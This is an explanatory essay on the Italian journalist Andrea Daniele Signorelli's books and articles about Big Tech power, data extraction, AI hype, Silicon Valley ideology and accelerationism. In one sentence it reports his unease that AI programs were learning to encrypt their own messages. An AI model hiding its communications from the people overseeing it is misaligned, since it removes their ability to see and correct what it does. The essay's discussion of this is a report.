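# Andrea Daniele Signorelli on Big Tech power and Silicon Valley ideology

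## Who is Signorelli, and where does he write about the technology industry?

Andrea Daniele Signorelli (born 1982) is an Italian freelance journalist and author who writes about the relationship between new technologies, politics and society. Three of his books cover this subject, and he has written about artificial intelligence (AI) and the American companies that build it since at least 2017.

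Signorelli writes in Italian, mostly for general readers. His contributor profile in the architecture and design magazine Domus, *Signorelli Andrea Daniele*, lists the daily newspapers La Stampa and Domani, the technology magazine Wired and the online cultural review Il Tascabile among his outlets. His speaker profile for the International Journalism Festival, *Andrea Daniele Signorelli*, adds the daily Repubblica and credits him as author of the podcast *Crash*, subtitled "The Key to Digital".

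"Big Tech" usually means the few largest technology companies, chiefly Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta (which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is a younger company that grew with Microsoft's money and computing power and needs separate treatment.

### Guerre di Rete and Digital Conflicts

Signorelli also writes for Guerre di Rete ("network wars"), a small Italian journalism project founded by the journalist Carola Frediani. In *Trump tech policy*, Frediani (2024) wrote that the project covers the point where cybersecurity, surveillance, privacy, online censorship, AI, human rights, politics and work meet and clash. Guerre di Rete began in the summer of 2018 as a free weekly email. According to Basili (2026), in *Ciao Carola*, Frediani was then leaving journalism as a profession after eighteen years and wrote the newsletter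 in her spare time. In March 2022 the project added a website, GuerrediRete.it, together with Cyber Saiyan, a community of cybersecurity professionals. By November 2024 the newsletter had more than 14,000 subscribers.

Volunteers run Guerre di Rete, readers fund it through donations, and it accepts no sponsors or advertising. This is unusual for a publication that covers the technology industry. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and many publishers depend on one or both of them for readers or income. Guerre di Rete avoids that dependence, although it sends its newsletter through Substack, an American platform. Basili describes its method as "slow journalism", in which writers do not follow the daily news cycle and take the time to check sources and explain the context of events.

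Much of the project's angle comes from Frediani's career. Bassani (2026) recounts in *Si è spenta Carola Frediani, voce di riferimento del giornalismo italiano* that she covered social media and then digital rights at La Stampa between 2015 and 2018. She later worked on security for Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. For her, cybersecurity meant protecting activists, journalists and other people exposed to surveillance as much as protecting machines. She died after an illness in June 2026, aged 51.

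The coverage regularly deals with corporate power. In the issue of 16 November 2024, Frediani reported that the European Commission had just fined Meta almost €800 million, accusing it of stifling competition by tying its classified-advertising service, Marketplace, to Facebook. In the Commission's view, Meta used its position in social networking to get ahead in classified advertising. The case is a small example of a problem that critics of Big Tech call concentration, in which a few companies control a market or the data, chips, computing power and money that AI development needs.

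Signorelli writes for GuerrediRete.it under his byline. One of his articles there, listed in Guerre di Rete's *Il riepilogo del mese*, has a title that translates as "The artificial intelligence bubble is about to burst".

Signorelli's contribution to the project's English newsletter, Digital Conflicts, is harder to identify. He and Frediani launched it in 2024 as a twice-monthly newsletter for an international audience, with particular attention to Europe. Frediani said at the time that it would mainly carry over the Italian newsletter, with some additions and changes for foreign readers. She signed the Italian newsletter herself, so an opinion in Digital Conflicts may well have started out as hers, and the masthead alone is weak evidence that it was Signorelli's.

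The newsletter seems to have run for about a year. The online directory Reletter, in *Digital Conflicts*, lists 24 issues, the last titled "Why the Paragon Case Won't Go Away". (Paragon is an Israeli spyware company at the centre of an Italian surveillance scandal.) That title closely matches the Italian issue of 16 June 2025, *Perché (il caso) Paragon è persistente* (Frediani, 2025), so the final English issue dates from around then. Three of the last five issues were about Paragon. Another covered the dealings of Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, with Italy and the EU, and the fifth covered the fight against deepfakes and disinformation.

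### Rivoluzione artificiale

Signorelli set out his early thinking about AI in *Rivoluzione artificiale* ("Artificial revolution"), which Informant published in June 2017 and Ledizioni, a Milan publisher, reissued in April 2019. The subtitle translates as "Man in the age of intelligent machines". Both editions appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they predate the boom in generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request. The software described in the book's opening pages mostly recognises, sorts and predicts.

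Signorelli (2019), in *Rivoluzione artificiale*, takes up the question the mathematician Alan Turing posed in 1950, whether machines can think, and answers that they cannot. He argues that people can, however, feed a machine so much data that it begins to find connections. For example, when a user uploads a group photo to Facebook, the software compares the faces in it with the user's earlier photos and friends' profiles, then predicts who is in the picture and suggests their names. He finds the same ability behind Gmail's spam filter and Amazon's book recommendations. He adds that a program that learns to spot cats in photos still does not know what a cat is. This account fits the software of 2017 reasonably well, but it fits the models of 2026 much less well.

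The Facebook example is also a case of data extraction, in which companies collect records of what people do and make online and use them to sell advertising or train AI. Signorelli predicted that virtual assistants would "suck" information out of social media profiles, apps and browsing habits until they knew their users well enough to anticipate them. When he wrote, text-based assistants needed human operators to handle complicated requests, and no assistant could organise a whole trip. He thought it was only a matter of time before they improved, and they did. His reservation about the data gathering is a two-word aside, "privacy permettendo" (privacy permitting).

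The opening chapter then turns to history, the part closest to Signorelli's later subjects. He describes two rival schools of AI research in the 1950s. The dominant one, symbolic AI, tried to give the computer every rule it would need. To have it translate from Italian into English, for example, a programmer would have to supply the grammar and vocabulary of both languages. This approach worked for chess and mathematics, which have clear rules, but failed badly at translation. A small minority wanted machines to learn from data by trial and error, as brains seem to. One of them, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, built the Perceptron, a machine of cables, motors and dials connected to 400 light detectors, to simulate eight neurons. The links between the neurons responsible for an answer grew stronger when it was right and weaker when it was wrong.

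Today's neural networks still learn by adjusting the strength of such links, though they now have billions of them. Engineers call these strengths weights, or parameters. A company that pays to train a model owns the resulting weights. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A company that keeps its weights private sells access to the model and can change or withdraw that access.

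Signorelli contrasts the promises made for the Perceptron with what it could do. In 1958 the New York Times presented it as an electronic brain that taught itself, would perceive and identify its surroundings without human training within a year, and might someday explore other planets. The prototype weighed five tonnes, filled a room and could tell right from left. The US Navy was funding the work, and Signorelli suspects that Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the machine, exaggerated to secure the money. In fairness to Rosenblatt, Signorelli also quotes a 1962 preface in which he complained about well-meaning popularisers who insisted on writing "perceptron" with a capital P. Still, Signorelli would later return, in cases involving far more money, to this pattern of an inventor trying to please a funder, a newspaper announcing a marvel and a machine that could do very little.

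The table of contents suggests which questions seemed urgent to him in those years. The first chapter covers how AI works and whether it could ever surpass human beings. The second is on ethics, and most of it concerns what people might owe to machines: whether an AI could be conscious, and whether robots should have rights to life, procreation, speech, the vote and freedom from slavery. Signorelli points out in the opening pages that people build these machines to work for them, so granting the machines basic rights could remove the reason for building them.

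The third chapter covers dangers to humans. At 18 pages, it is by far the shortest of the first three chapters; the ethics chapter has 28. Its headings include existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently wreck its future), biased algorithms, predictive policing, the race to build autonomous weapons and "the collapse of reality". At the time, people were already arguing about bias and policing in software that was in use. The fourth chapter is about work.

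He was alarmed about the future of work and wrote of "the spectre of mass unemployment". Software was already searching case law for law firms and helping doctors to spot skin cancer, so skilled jobs were now under threat too. He called any hope of stopping or even slowing the change vain, since it seemed irreversible. He thought people could instead imagine a society in which work no longer dominated life, with the help of measures such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they have a job.

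His answer is political, which sets him apart from techno-solutionism, the belief that technology offers the best solution to social and political problems. He complained that politicians were late to address a subject that could become a priority within a few years. But he also took the technology's advance as given and left politicians to adapt to it. Technology companies talk about inevitability in much the same way, and they benefit because people are less likely to regulate something they think can't be stopped. In 2017, Signorelli did not yet treat inevitability as a claim that served anyone's interests.

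Signorelli's chapter on work lists two headings under "new utopias": accelerationism and "Fully Automated Luxury Communism", the idea that machines could produce plenty for everyone once their output belonged to all. Given that pairing, "accelerationism" almost certainly means the left-wing current of the 2010s, whose supporters wanted to speed up automation in order to get beyond wage labour and capitalism. The Silicon Valley movement that now goes by a similar name accepts capitalism and wants AI to advance as fast as possible with little regulation.

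The book says little about corporate power. Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM appear in the opening pages, but as companies investing heavily in virtual assistants. None of the 22 section headings mentions a company, a monopoly or the trade in personal data. In 2017 Signorelli was mainly asking what intelligent machines would do to people, and he treated the question of who owned them as a side issue at most.

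### From Technosapiens to Simulacri digitali

*Technosapiens*, published by D Editore in 2021, argues the thesis in its subtitle, "how the human being turns into a machine". This reverses the subject of Signorelli's first book, *Rivoluzione artificiale* (2017), in which machines take on human abilities and perhaps, one day, a claim to human rights. One example in the first book hints at the later idea. A software assistant has learned that its owner phones their mother on Wednesdays and issues a reminder, so the owner follows a prompt instead of remembering to call.

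By his third book on technology, *Simulacri digitali* ("Digital simulacra"), Signorelli (2025) had made tech companies and the stories they tell about the future his central subject.

These texts support different kinds of claims. *Rivoluzione artificiale* explains its subject for a general audience. Signorelli bases its historical pages on other people's reporting, mainly articles in the New York Times and MIT Technology Review, and on a few scientific papers, so the book is better evidence of what he found important than of anything he uncovered himself. *Technosapiens* and *Simulacri digitali* are book-length essays in which he interprets the technology and the industry behind it. The article on the AI bubble is journalistic analysis with a forecast in its title, and it is the easiest of his writings on the industry to check against events.

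## How does he explain the power of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI?

Signorelli has not set out a single theory of corporate power. Critics of Big Tech usually base one on four claims: the companies take data from users, own the computing and the channels that reach customers, buy into promising start-ups, and influence the governments that might restrain them. He argues for the first claim in *Rivoluzione artificiale* and supplies some material for the second. The published extracts of his journalism contain a hint or two about start-ups and governments, but no argument.

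### Data and computing

Signorelli begins his account of data with ELIZA, a program written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in 1966 that parodied a psychotherapist by answering questions with more questions. In 2017, Signorelli asked why the industry suddenly expected chatbots to be its next big product when they were already fifty years old. He answered that computers had become powerful enough to analyse the enormous quantity of data that people produce every day on the web, on social networks and through connected devices.

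He did not draw out the consequence for competition. If data and computing power together make the product good, companies that already have both start with a lead, and each new user widens it by supplying more data. He also did not discuss control of distribution. He named the assistants of Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, but did not mention that all four reached people largely through phones, computers or speakers that already ran those companies' software.

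Events since then support Signorelli's argument about computing power better than his argument about data. OpenAI had no social network or phone when it launched ChatGPT. It trained its models largely on text from the public web, so private user data mattered less than his account would suggest. But it did need computing power, which Microsoft supplied.

Few institutions can pay for computing on this scale. Gruppo 2003's *Ricerca e democrazia nell'epoca delle Big Tech* (2026), a report by an Italian scientists' association, put the combined market value of Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, at about $22.1 trillion. It also found that the relationship between public and private AI research had changed structurally in three years. Market value reflects investors' expectations, so it is a measure of resources but a poor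 measure of control. Still, a company with that backing can raise money for data centres in a way that no university can.

### Facebook's photo tags

The clearest example of data extraction in Signorelli's own writing comes at the start of his first book, where he describes Facebook suggesting who is in a photo. Users had posted their old pictures for friends to see, and Facebook also used them as material for recognising faces.

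Signorelli concluded that AI had already arrived and that people used it all the time, "often without even knowing it". He used that phrase to show how common the software had become, though it also raises the question of consent. In those pages he did not ask who else might want a system that can identify strangers.

Other people did press the question of consent. Illinois law requires companies to get permission before collecting data about people's faces, and in 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users there. That November, Meta announced it would shut down its facial recognition system and delete the stored face data of more than a billion people. So a company can be made to give up data it has extracted, but it took about ten years, and Facebook could use the data in the meantime.

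### Start-ups and governments

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies announced that Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of it, a stake they valued at about $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft can gain from OpenAI's growth as a part owner, and it also earns money by selling OpenAI computing. It does not have full control, since it gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing orders in the same deal. Google and Amazon have similar ties to Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude.

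Signorelli comes closest to this subject in his October 2025 article on the AI bubble. The summary Guerre di Rete printed above the extract mentions "opaque financial manoeuvres", and in the extract he writes that nobody has a clear, sustainable business model for ChatGPT and its competitors. A company whose revenue doesn't cover its costs depends on its funders, which would explain much of Microsoft's influence, but he does not draw that conclusion there.

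Marco Boscolo, a colleague of Signorelli's at Guerre di Rete, has reported on the start-up question directly. His article, excerpted in Guerre di Rete's *Geopolitica tecnologica* (2026), describes a study which found that Google had spent 15 years building a network of influence over thousands of digital companies. Competition rules mostly don't catch this. Aline Blankertz, an economist and co-author of the study, told Boscolo that Google has a very direct say in which technologies those companies develop and favours those that suit its own business model. Their evidence supports the third step better than anything Signorelli has published.

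He makes no argument about the companies' influence on governments either. The reporting on this in his circle came from Frediani, who noted in November 2024 how quickly technology executives had congratulated Donald Trump on his election. She suggested that they might have feared retaliation or hoped for an ally against regulation, including European rules. Trump had said that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, phoned him to complain about €13 billion in back taxes that Apple owed in Ireland. Her two explanations have opposite implications for how much power the companies hold, because executives who flatter a president out of fear are not the stronger party.

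### Which systems get built, and for whom

Signorelli also doesn't say outright how concentration affects AI. His April 2026 article on AI in war comes closest, since it deals with what happens when a powerful customer gets general-purpose models made by a few companies. It covers ChatGPT, Claude and Maven, a military system made by the American data company Palantir that shows battlefield information on a map. In the extract published by Guerre di Rete, he argues that once speed becomes the overriding aim, humans are almost an obstacle to the machine. Software meant to support a decision then risks making it, while officers merely certify their approval. He cites a comparison in which Maven's interface forces users to inspect and interpret the data themselves, whereas a generative model's answers are easier to get and harder to check.

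This is a good argument about military judgement, but it bears only indirectly on concentration, since it would hold just as well if fifty companies sold such models. An army that buys a general-purpose model gets a product designed to give the public quick, fluent answers, and with few suppliers it is unlikely to find one designed for slow checking.

He proposes no remedy for concentration. The universal basic income he suggested in his first book would not change who owns the machines.

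### Tafani's stronger claim

The Italian philosopher Daniela Tafani makes the whole argument in *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024). Like Signorelli in 2017, she holds that machine learning finds statistical patterns in data and involves no thought. Building such systems takes vast amounts of data and computing power, and in her view only the technology monopolies have both, because their market position lets them intercept people's data. Their business depends on mass surveillance. Where the law forbids it, she says, they systematically break the law and bet that it will give way first, as Facebook did unsuccessfully in Illinois.

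She argues that the companies can gain political influence without bribes, by spreading stories until these become common sense. Regulators then consult industry lobbyists as experts because both sides already share the same assumptions. One of her examples is the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where "digitalisation" gradually replaced "surveillance" in official documents. Another is the belief that existing law doesn't cover AI. Legislators who accept it keep writing new laws for the latest product, though ordinary law on products and services already applies. Companies also encourage people to think of software as a kind of person. If a program that predicts how individuals will behave discriminates, its maker can offer to teach it ethics, whereas the maker of any other faulty product would have to take it off the market.

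Tafani concludes from this that the political problem is the gap between the monopolies' interests and the public's. She rejects the usual framing of it as alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on human values and intentions. She would rather see systems that people can use freely and that give workers more power.

Tafani is right that alignment alone would not help the public much, since a perfectly obedient model would serve a monopoly's interests. But monopoly and misalignment can both be problems, and a public laboratory with no shareholders could still train a model that learned to do something nobody wanted. She can set that possibility aside because she thinks so little of the technology. In 2024 she called the replacement of human workers a myth with no basis in the current state of AI, which in her view mostly produced mediocre automation. By late 2026 the best models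 often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes that part of her essay less convincing now.

In his earlier writing, Signorelli disagreed with Tafani on several of these questions. He treated mass unemployment as an urgent threat, while Tafani lists "the end of work" among the industry's stories. He thought it vain to try to slow the machines down. Tafani argues that talk of inevitability hides the people who make the choices. He also found it disturbing that programs were learning to encrypt their own messages, and wondered how far they might go. She thinks this sort of question distracts from the companies. By 2025 their views were closer. In the extract that Guerre di Rete published from his bubble article, he warned that the excitement about AI could end in a "colossal" disappointment. Tafani had already argued that venture capitalists do not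 need a technology to work, so long as people believe in it until the investors get their money back. But he describes hype as a likely mistake rather than, as she does, a method. He does not take up her conclusion about alignment in his texts.

### Would more competition make AI safer?

Tafani (2025), in *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, discusses the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, who took part in a 1913 debate on US competition law. Brandeis said that a country could either use rules to preserve competition or accept private monopolies and regulate them. He considered this a choice between forms of government, and only secondarily an economic one.

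His point also applies to AI. When there are several strong suppliers, users who distrust how one company handles personal data can switch to another, a hidden flaw in one model does not affect everyone at once, and no single board decides what a billion people's assistant will refuse to do. Open-weight models have the added benefit that outside researchers can examine them without the maker's permission.

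Customers can see a model's price and abilities far more easily than they can see how carefully its maker tested it, so companies in a close race have a reason to cut testing. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once other people have copies. Competition is probably a good remedy for surveillance and unaccountable power, the risks Tafani cares about most, but it is a poor remedy for accidents and misuse unless a regulator holds every competitor to the same safety rules.

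### The evidence in late 2026

User numbers support the idea that a few companies dominate. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one. Gemini's growth seems to come from distribution, since Google can put the app in front of people who already use its phones and search engine. ChatGPT's lead is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI started with no such audience and still reached the public before Google. This suggests that distribution helps a company catch up more than it protects against newcomers.

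The leaders' advantage in quality is small. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The true gap is wider because the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased models, but a three-month lead is still a weak basis for a monopoly.

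The US Federal Trade Commission, which handles both consumer protection and competition, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. This is evidence against any claim that the companies have captured the government outright, but it matters less to the question of concentration, because the inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, not market power. The commission and the Justice Department had examined market power earlier, under President Biden. Frediani reported that they opened cases and inquiries into anticompetitive practices that covered Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

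Cheap rivals hurt some of these companies much more than others. If a business can download a model nearly as good as ChatGPT, OpenAI has to cut its prices or offer something better. But the business still needs computers to run the model, and the strongest open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary laptop. Many customers will rent computing power from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. If lower prices lead people to use AI more, those three may rent out more of it.

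Some of the owners have acted as if they expect this. La Stampa's *I grandi della Silicon Valley uniti per difendere l'intelligenza artificiale aperta* reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had signed a letter defending open AI while the US government was considering how to respond to Chinese competition. Nvidia sells chips regardless of which model wins. Amazon has gone further and released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, which Raschka estimated was about six months behind the leading closed models.

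The companies that own the computing power are not entirely safe. Microsoft would lose money on its stake in OpenAI if cheap models ruined OpenAI's business, and OpenAI might then be unable to pay for all the cloud services it has ordered. The owners are also investing on the assumption that customers will keep needing enormous data centres, and smaller models that run well on a phone would reduce that need. So far, however, cheap models have mainly threatened the companies that sell access to models, and Signorelli's doubts about ChatGPT's business model apply much more to OpenAI than to Microsoft or Google.

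## What does he say Silicon Valley believes, and how does that steer AI?

A company that loses money on its main product has to persuade investors that later profits will cover the losses, and *Simulacri digitali* is about this kind of persuasion. According to ADD Editore, which published the book in 2025, stories about technology may now do more than the technology itself to shape the present and the future. The publisher calls these stories rigged and says that people with something to gain use marketing, storytelling and finance to create an illusion of the future, which they then use to change the real world for political, economic or speculative purposes.

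The speculative purpose matches Tafani's point that venture capitalists need people's belief more than a working product. Similarly, a government may hand out subsidies or postpone rules because it believes a forecast that a technology will change everything.

Signorelli came to the subject through journalism. In a September 2026 interview with Federica Basili for the Italian news site Giornalettismo, he said he had started out in an online newsroom where people talked constantly about search rankings and social media. Around 2014, when most Italian technology writers were covering products, he began to think algorithms were having a disproportionate effect on the quality of information and on who saw it.

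### What is a digital simulacrum?

A simulacrum is an image or imitation. Signorelli takes his version of the idea from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who argued that in postmodern society simulation was replacing reality, as if a map were replacing the territory. One of Baudrillard's examples, as Signorelli tells it, is jogging. People once ran because it was the fastest way to get somewhere, and now they buy special equipment and go out in the morning to simulate running. Signorelli's other example is locally grown food, which is now a label for the way people ordinarily ate until recently.

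Signorelli objects to the way Big Tech companies push into people's lives, which he calls "violent, pervasive, distracting", and to their aim of changing people's experiences to suit the companies' interests. He sees this in AI, smart cities and cryptocurrencies. But he told Basili that it would be wrong, and out of date, to call the online world false and the offline world true.

Signorelli's simulacra have owners, whereas Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981) describes a whole culture that nobody in particular runs. This makes the idea more useful to a journalist, who can ask who owns a simulacrum and how it earns money. It also makes the idea less distinctive, because Signorelli could make most of his complaint about companies' interests without the word "simulacrum".

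The word "simulacrum" is more useful for discussing promised immortality, which the book also covers. Some companies offer "deadbots", chatbots that imitate the personality of someone who has died, for friends and relatives to talk to. Chiara Crescenzi, who wrote about them for Guerre di Rete in October 2025, thought a deadbot might help people grieve but carried considerable risks to privacy and security. A deadbot is a simulacrum in a strong sense, because the person it imitates is no longer there for comparison. By Signorelli's test, though, the incentives of the company running it matter more than the imitation. A firm that charges a monthly fee earns more the longer a customer keeps talking, and a customer who has finished grieving may cancel.

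### The metaverse

In October 2025, the Science Fiction Festival in Trieste invited Signorelli to discuss the book. In its notice, *Simulacri digitali. La realtà sta venendo sostituita dal digitale?* (2025), the festival asked whether simulacra such as the metaverse and AI bots were a real threat or only a marketing narrative from Silicon Valley. The following year, Signorelli combined the two views in his answer to Basili, describing the metaverse as a real attempt to replace part of life that failed because people did not want it.

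In 2021, Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta and made the metaverse, a three-dimensional virtual world, the company's main project. Signorelli accepts that virtual reality makes sense for games, or for training people to handle unusual situations. But Zuckerberg wanted people to use it for ordinary social life, such as meeting friends, going out and doing sport, which they could already do perfectly well in the physical world.

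Basili asked whether people had felt a need for this, and Signorelli replied that the need was Zuckerberg's. A virtual world would have given Meta an endless supply of data to turn into money. It would also have let Meta reach people through its own headsets and operating system, when it had always depended on other companies' devices. Events at the time support this second motive. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta's finance chief estimated that the change would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022.

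Between 2021 and 2025, Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes the headsets, lost more than $70 billion, though that sum also covers its work on smart glasses. Zuckerberg's idea of the future therefore directed a huge amount of money to a product that few people had asked for, which fits the thesis of *Simulacri digitali*. But the case also counts against the thesis as a claim about everyone else, because people stayed away despite Zuckerberg's huge marketing budget and billions of existing users.

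Signorelli says the metaverse failed because it required people to leave the physical world behind, whereas digital technology had until then succeeded by blending into physical life. For example, he reads reviews on Google Maps in the metro on his way to a shop, and he expects smart glasses to take this further. He calls the metaverse's demand almost an act of violence against people's desires. His explanation is plausible, but it depends on what the product did for people and hardly at all on the story they heard about it. The same explanation fits ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched as a research preview with little advertising and which people took up because they found it useful. Stories seem to influence investors' spending more reliably than the public's habits.

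### Techno-solutionism and the Californian Ideology

A common complaint about techno-solutionism is that it tries to solve problems hardly anyone has, as the metaverse did. Signorelli (2024), in *How the champions of Silicon Valley think*, connects this attitude with the "Californian Ideology", a mixture of hippie counterculture, New Age spirituality and anarcho-capitalism, the belief that markets could replace the state. (The article appeared in English in the magazine Maize under the name Andrea Signorelli, without "Daniele", so it is probably but not certainly his.) His main example is Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who studied Zen Buddhism, practised yoga and experimented with psychedelics. According to the article, the future that Californians imagined a decade ago has arrived, and the techno-solutionist thinking behind it is showing its limits.

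Although the counterculture distrusted big business as well as government, hippies and anarcho-capitalists both believe that individuals with the right tools can manage without institutions. People who believe this will tend to see a social problem as a gap in the market. To them, loneliness is a reason to build an AI companion, while reopening a youth club, which might help just as much, doesn't look like innovation. *Simulacri digitali* also covers relationships with robots.

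Techno-solutionism alone doesn't determine how fast AI should be developed. A person could believe that AI will cure diseases and still want ten years of testing first. Silicon Valley's form of accelerationism does call for speed, but no text by Signorelli on it could be found.

### The accelerationists' case

The best-known statement of accelerationism is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published in October 2023. Andreessen argues that economic growth makes people better off, and that societies which stop growing end up fighting over what they have. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are set to shrink and natural resource use has limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. He thinks free markets develop technology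 best because no central planner knows enough to direct it.

AI is especially important to this argument because intelligence helps with every other problem, including disease. Andreessen concludes that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths a form of murder.

Fortune (2023) criticised the manifesto as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism, combined with a tirade against collectivism, institutions and risk management. It noted that the text opens with the claim that "we are being lied to" and closes with a list of enemies, including credentialed experts in their ivory tower. The criticism is fair about the tone, but it doesn't address the argument about lives.

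Andreessen is right that delay can cause deaths, since a drug saves nobody while it waits for approval. But he leaves out the deaths that haste can cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would save a million lives a year, so that a year of extra safety testing would mean a million more deaths. If that testing also cut the chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people by one in 8,000, it would save a million lives on average, and the two effects would balance. The delay is justified if testing would cut the risk by more than that, so the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much testing helps, and calling delay murder does not help to settle either question.

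He also writes as if AI were a single thing that governments either speed up or slow down. But a rule can restrict a model that helps people make biological weapons without restricting a program that reads X-rays.

### Belief or profit?

Signorelli links an idea to a decision in the case of the metaverse, where Zuckerberg's vision determined what Meta funded. He draws no similar link to how quickly companies release AI or which rules they fight. Andreessen has described one for rules. *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, published by the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation based in Amsterdam, quotes his account of a visit to the White House under President Biden. He said that he and his companions heard that a re-elected Biden administration planned to choose two or three big technology firms and regulate them for national security, even if that meant classifying AI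 research. They walked out and decided in the car park to support Trump.

A believer in unrestricted technological growth would have made that decision, but so would an investor in start-ups, because a plan that favoured two or three large firms threatened the small ones Andreessen's company had invested in. TNI also warns that the story obscures other reasons for the Silicon Valley elite's shift to the right.

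The American technology writer Molly White thinks the investor's motive is usually enough of an explanation. In *Effective obfuscation* (2023), she argued that Silicon Valley's philosophies give thin intellectual cover to the industry's usual pursuit of money and power. She meant effective accelerationism, which Andreessen supported, and effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and have spent heavily on preventing AI disasters. If White is right, critics can learn more about a company from its finances than from what its founder reads.

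Signorelli's treatment of Zuckerberg agrees with White's. Wanting more data and its own device are ordinary business motives that any company in Meta's position might have had. In this account, the story about the future is a sales tool that would work the same way whether or not Zuckerberg believed it. White's objection therefore barely weakens the thesis of *Simulacri digitali*, which is about the effects of stories. It is a stronger objection to predicting what companies will do from what their founders believe.

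Ordinary competition can also explain the speed of release, without any appeal to ideology. Google had been cautious about offering its own chatbots to the public, but about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced a rival, Bard, with a demonstration that contained a factual error about a space telescope.

The dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a harder case. The board that removed him in November 2023 belonged to a non-profit with a duty to humanity, and several directors had ties to effective altruism or AI safety. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and people still disagree about how much safety concerns contributed. Whatever the reason, no one trying to maximise OpenAI's value would have removed him, so belief may have played a part. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, pressed for his return, and he was back within five days,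 in large part because of the money at stake.

### Movements that disagree

White groups effective altruists with accelerationists, and other critics use much broader groupings. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a loosely connected set of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. The T stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to live much longer or gain new senses and abilities. The EA stands for effective altruism, and the L for longtermism, which gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future.

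Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, because it lumps together movements that disagree. For example, Andreessen names existential risk among the ideas he opposes, while many longtermists consider reducing it the most important work anyone can do. In 2024 the two camps fought over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Groups close to effective altruism backed it, and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Elon Musk supported the bill although he owned an AI company, and OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed it. Because the label covers people on both sides, it doesn't help predict which rules a person will oppose.

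It may still help explain why so many people want to build such powerful machines at all. Most people in both camps agree that AI could exceed human intelligence and that this would be among the most important events in history, but they disagree about whether to hurry its development. Signorelli seems to doubt the premise they share, which gives him some reason to treat them as one group.

The "Californian Ideology" has the same weakness as TESCREAL. It puts Jobs's Buddhism and the anarcho-capitalists' dislike of the state under one name, although Andreessen's manifesto has plenty of that dislike and very little Buddhism. People in Silicon Valley also disagree about how fast to build AI, so the phrase "Silicon Valley believes", though convenient for a critic, is inaccurate on that question.

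### What the accelerationists got from Trump

If belief steers AI through politics, the accelerationists' support for Trump should have bought them the policies they wanted. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* presented the result in 2026 as an injury they had done to themselves. ("Decel" is accelerationist slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

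That headline is too sweeping. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Both moves were close to what Andreessen wanted. But Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology firms use to hire engineers from abroad, and that policy is hard to reconcile with a government trying to build quickly.

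The following September, Santucci (2026) reported in *Non solo dialettica. Cosa c'è da sapere sulla Super Intelligenza di Trump* that Trump had renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" and reached a safety agreement with Big Tech. The agreement is probably milder than a binding law, but readers of a manifesto that attacked risk management would not have expected it.

The accelerationists' beliefs affected their own decisions about whom to support. They influenced the president much less, because he had other supporters to please and other aims, such as reducing immigration. The new name he chose for the technology also fits the thesis of *Simulacri digitali* rather well. It describes AI by what its promoters expect it to become.

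### Warnings of catastrophe

Signorelli calls the religious tone of much talk about AI "digital millenarianism". Millenarians expect the present world to end, often in a disaster that leads to a better age. Signorelli told Basili that people now view AI through exactly this lens. He prefers to describe AI as a tool that society has built gradually since the 1940s, "laboratory after laboratory, scientist after scientist". His next book, *Storia umana dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("A human history of artificial intelligence"), which Laterza planned to publish in October 2026, follows the people involved, their philosophical quarrels and the cycles of euphoria and disappointment. Basili described it as a historical narrative, unlike Signorelli's earlier critical pamphlets.

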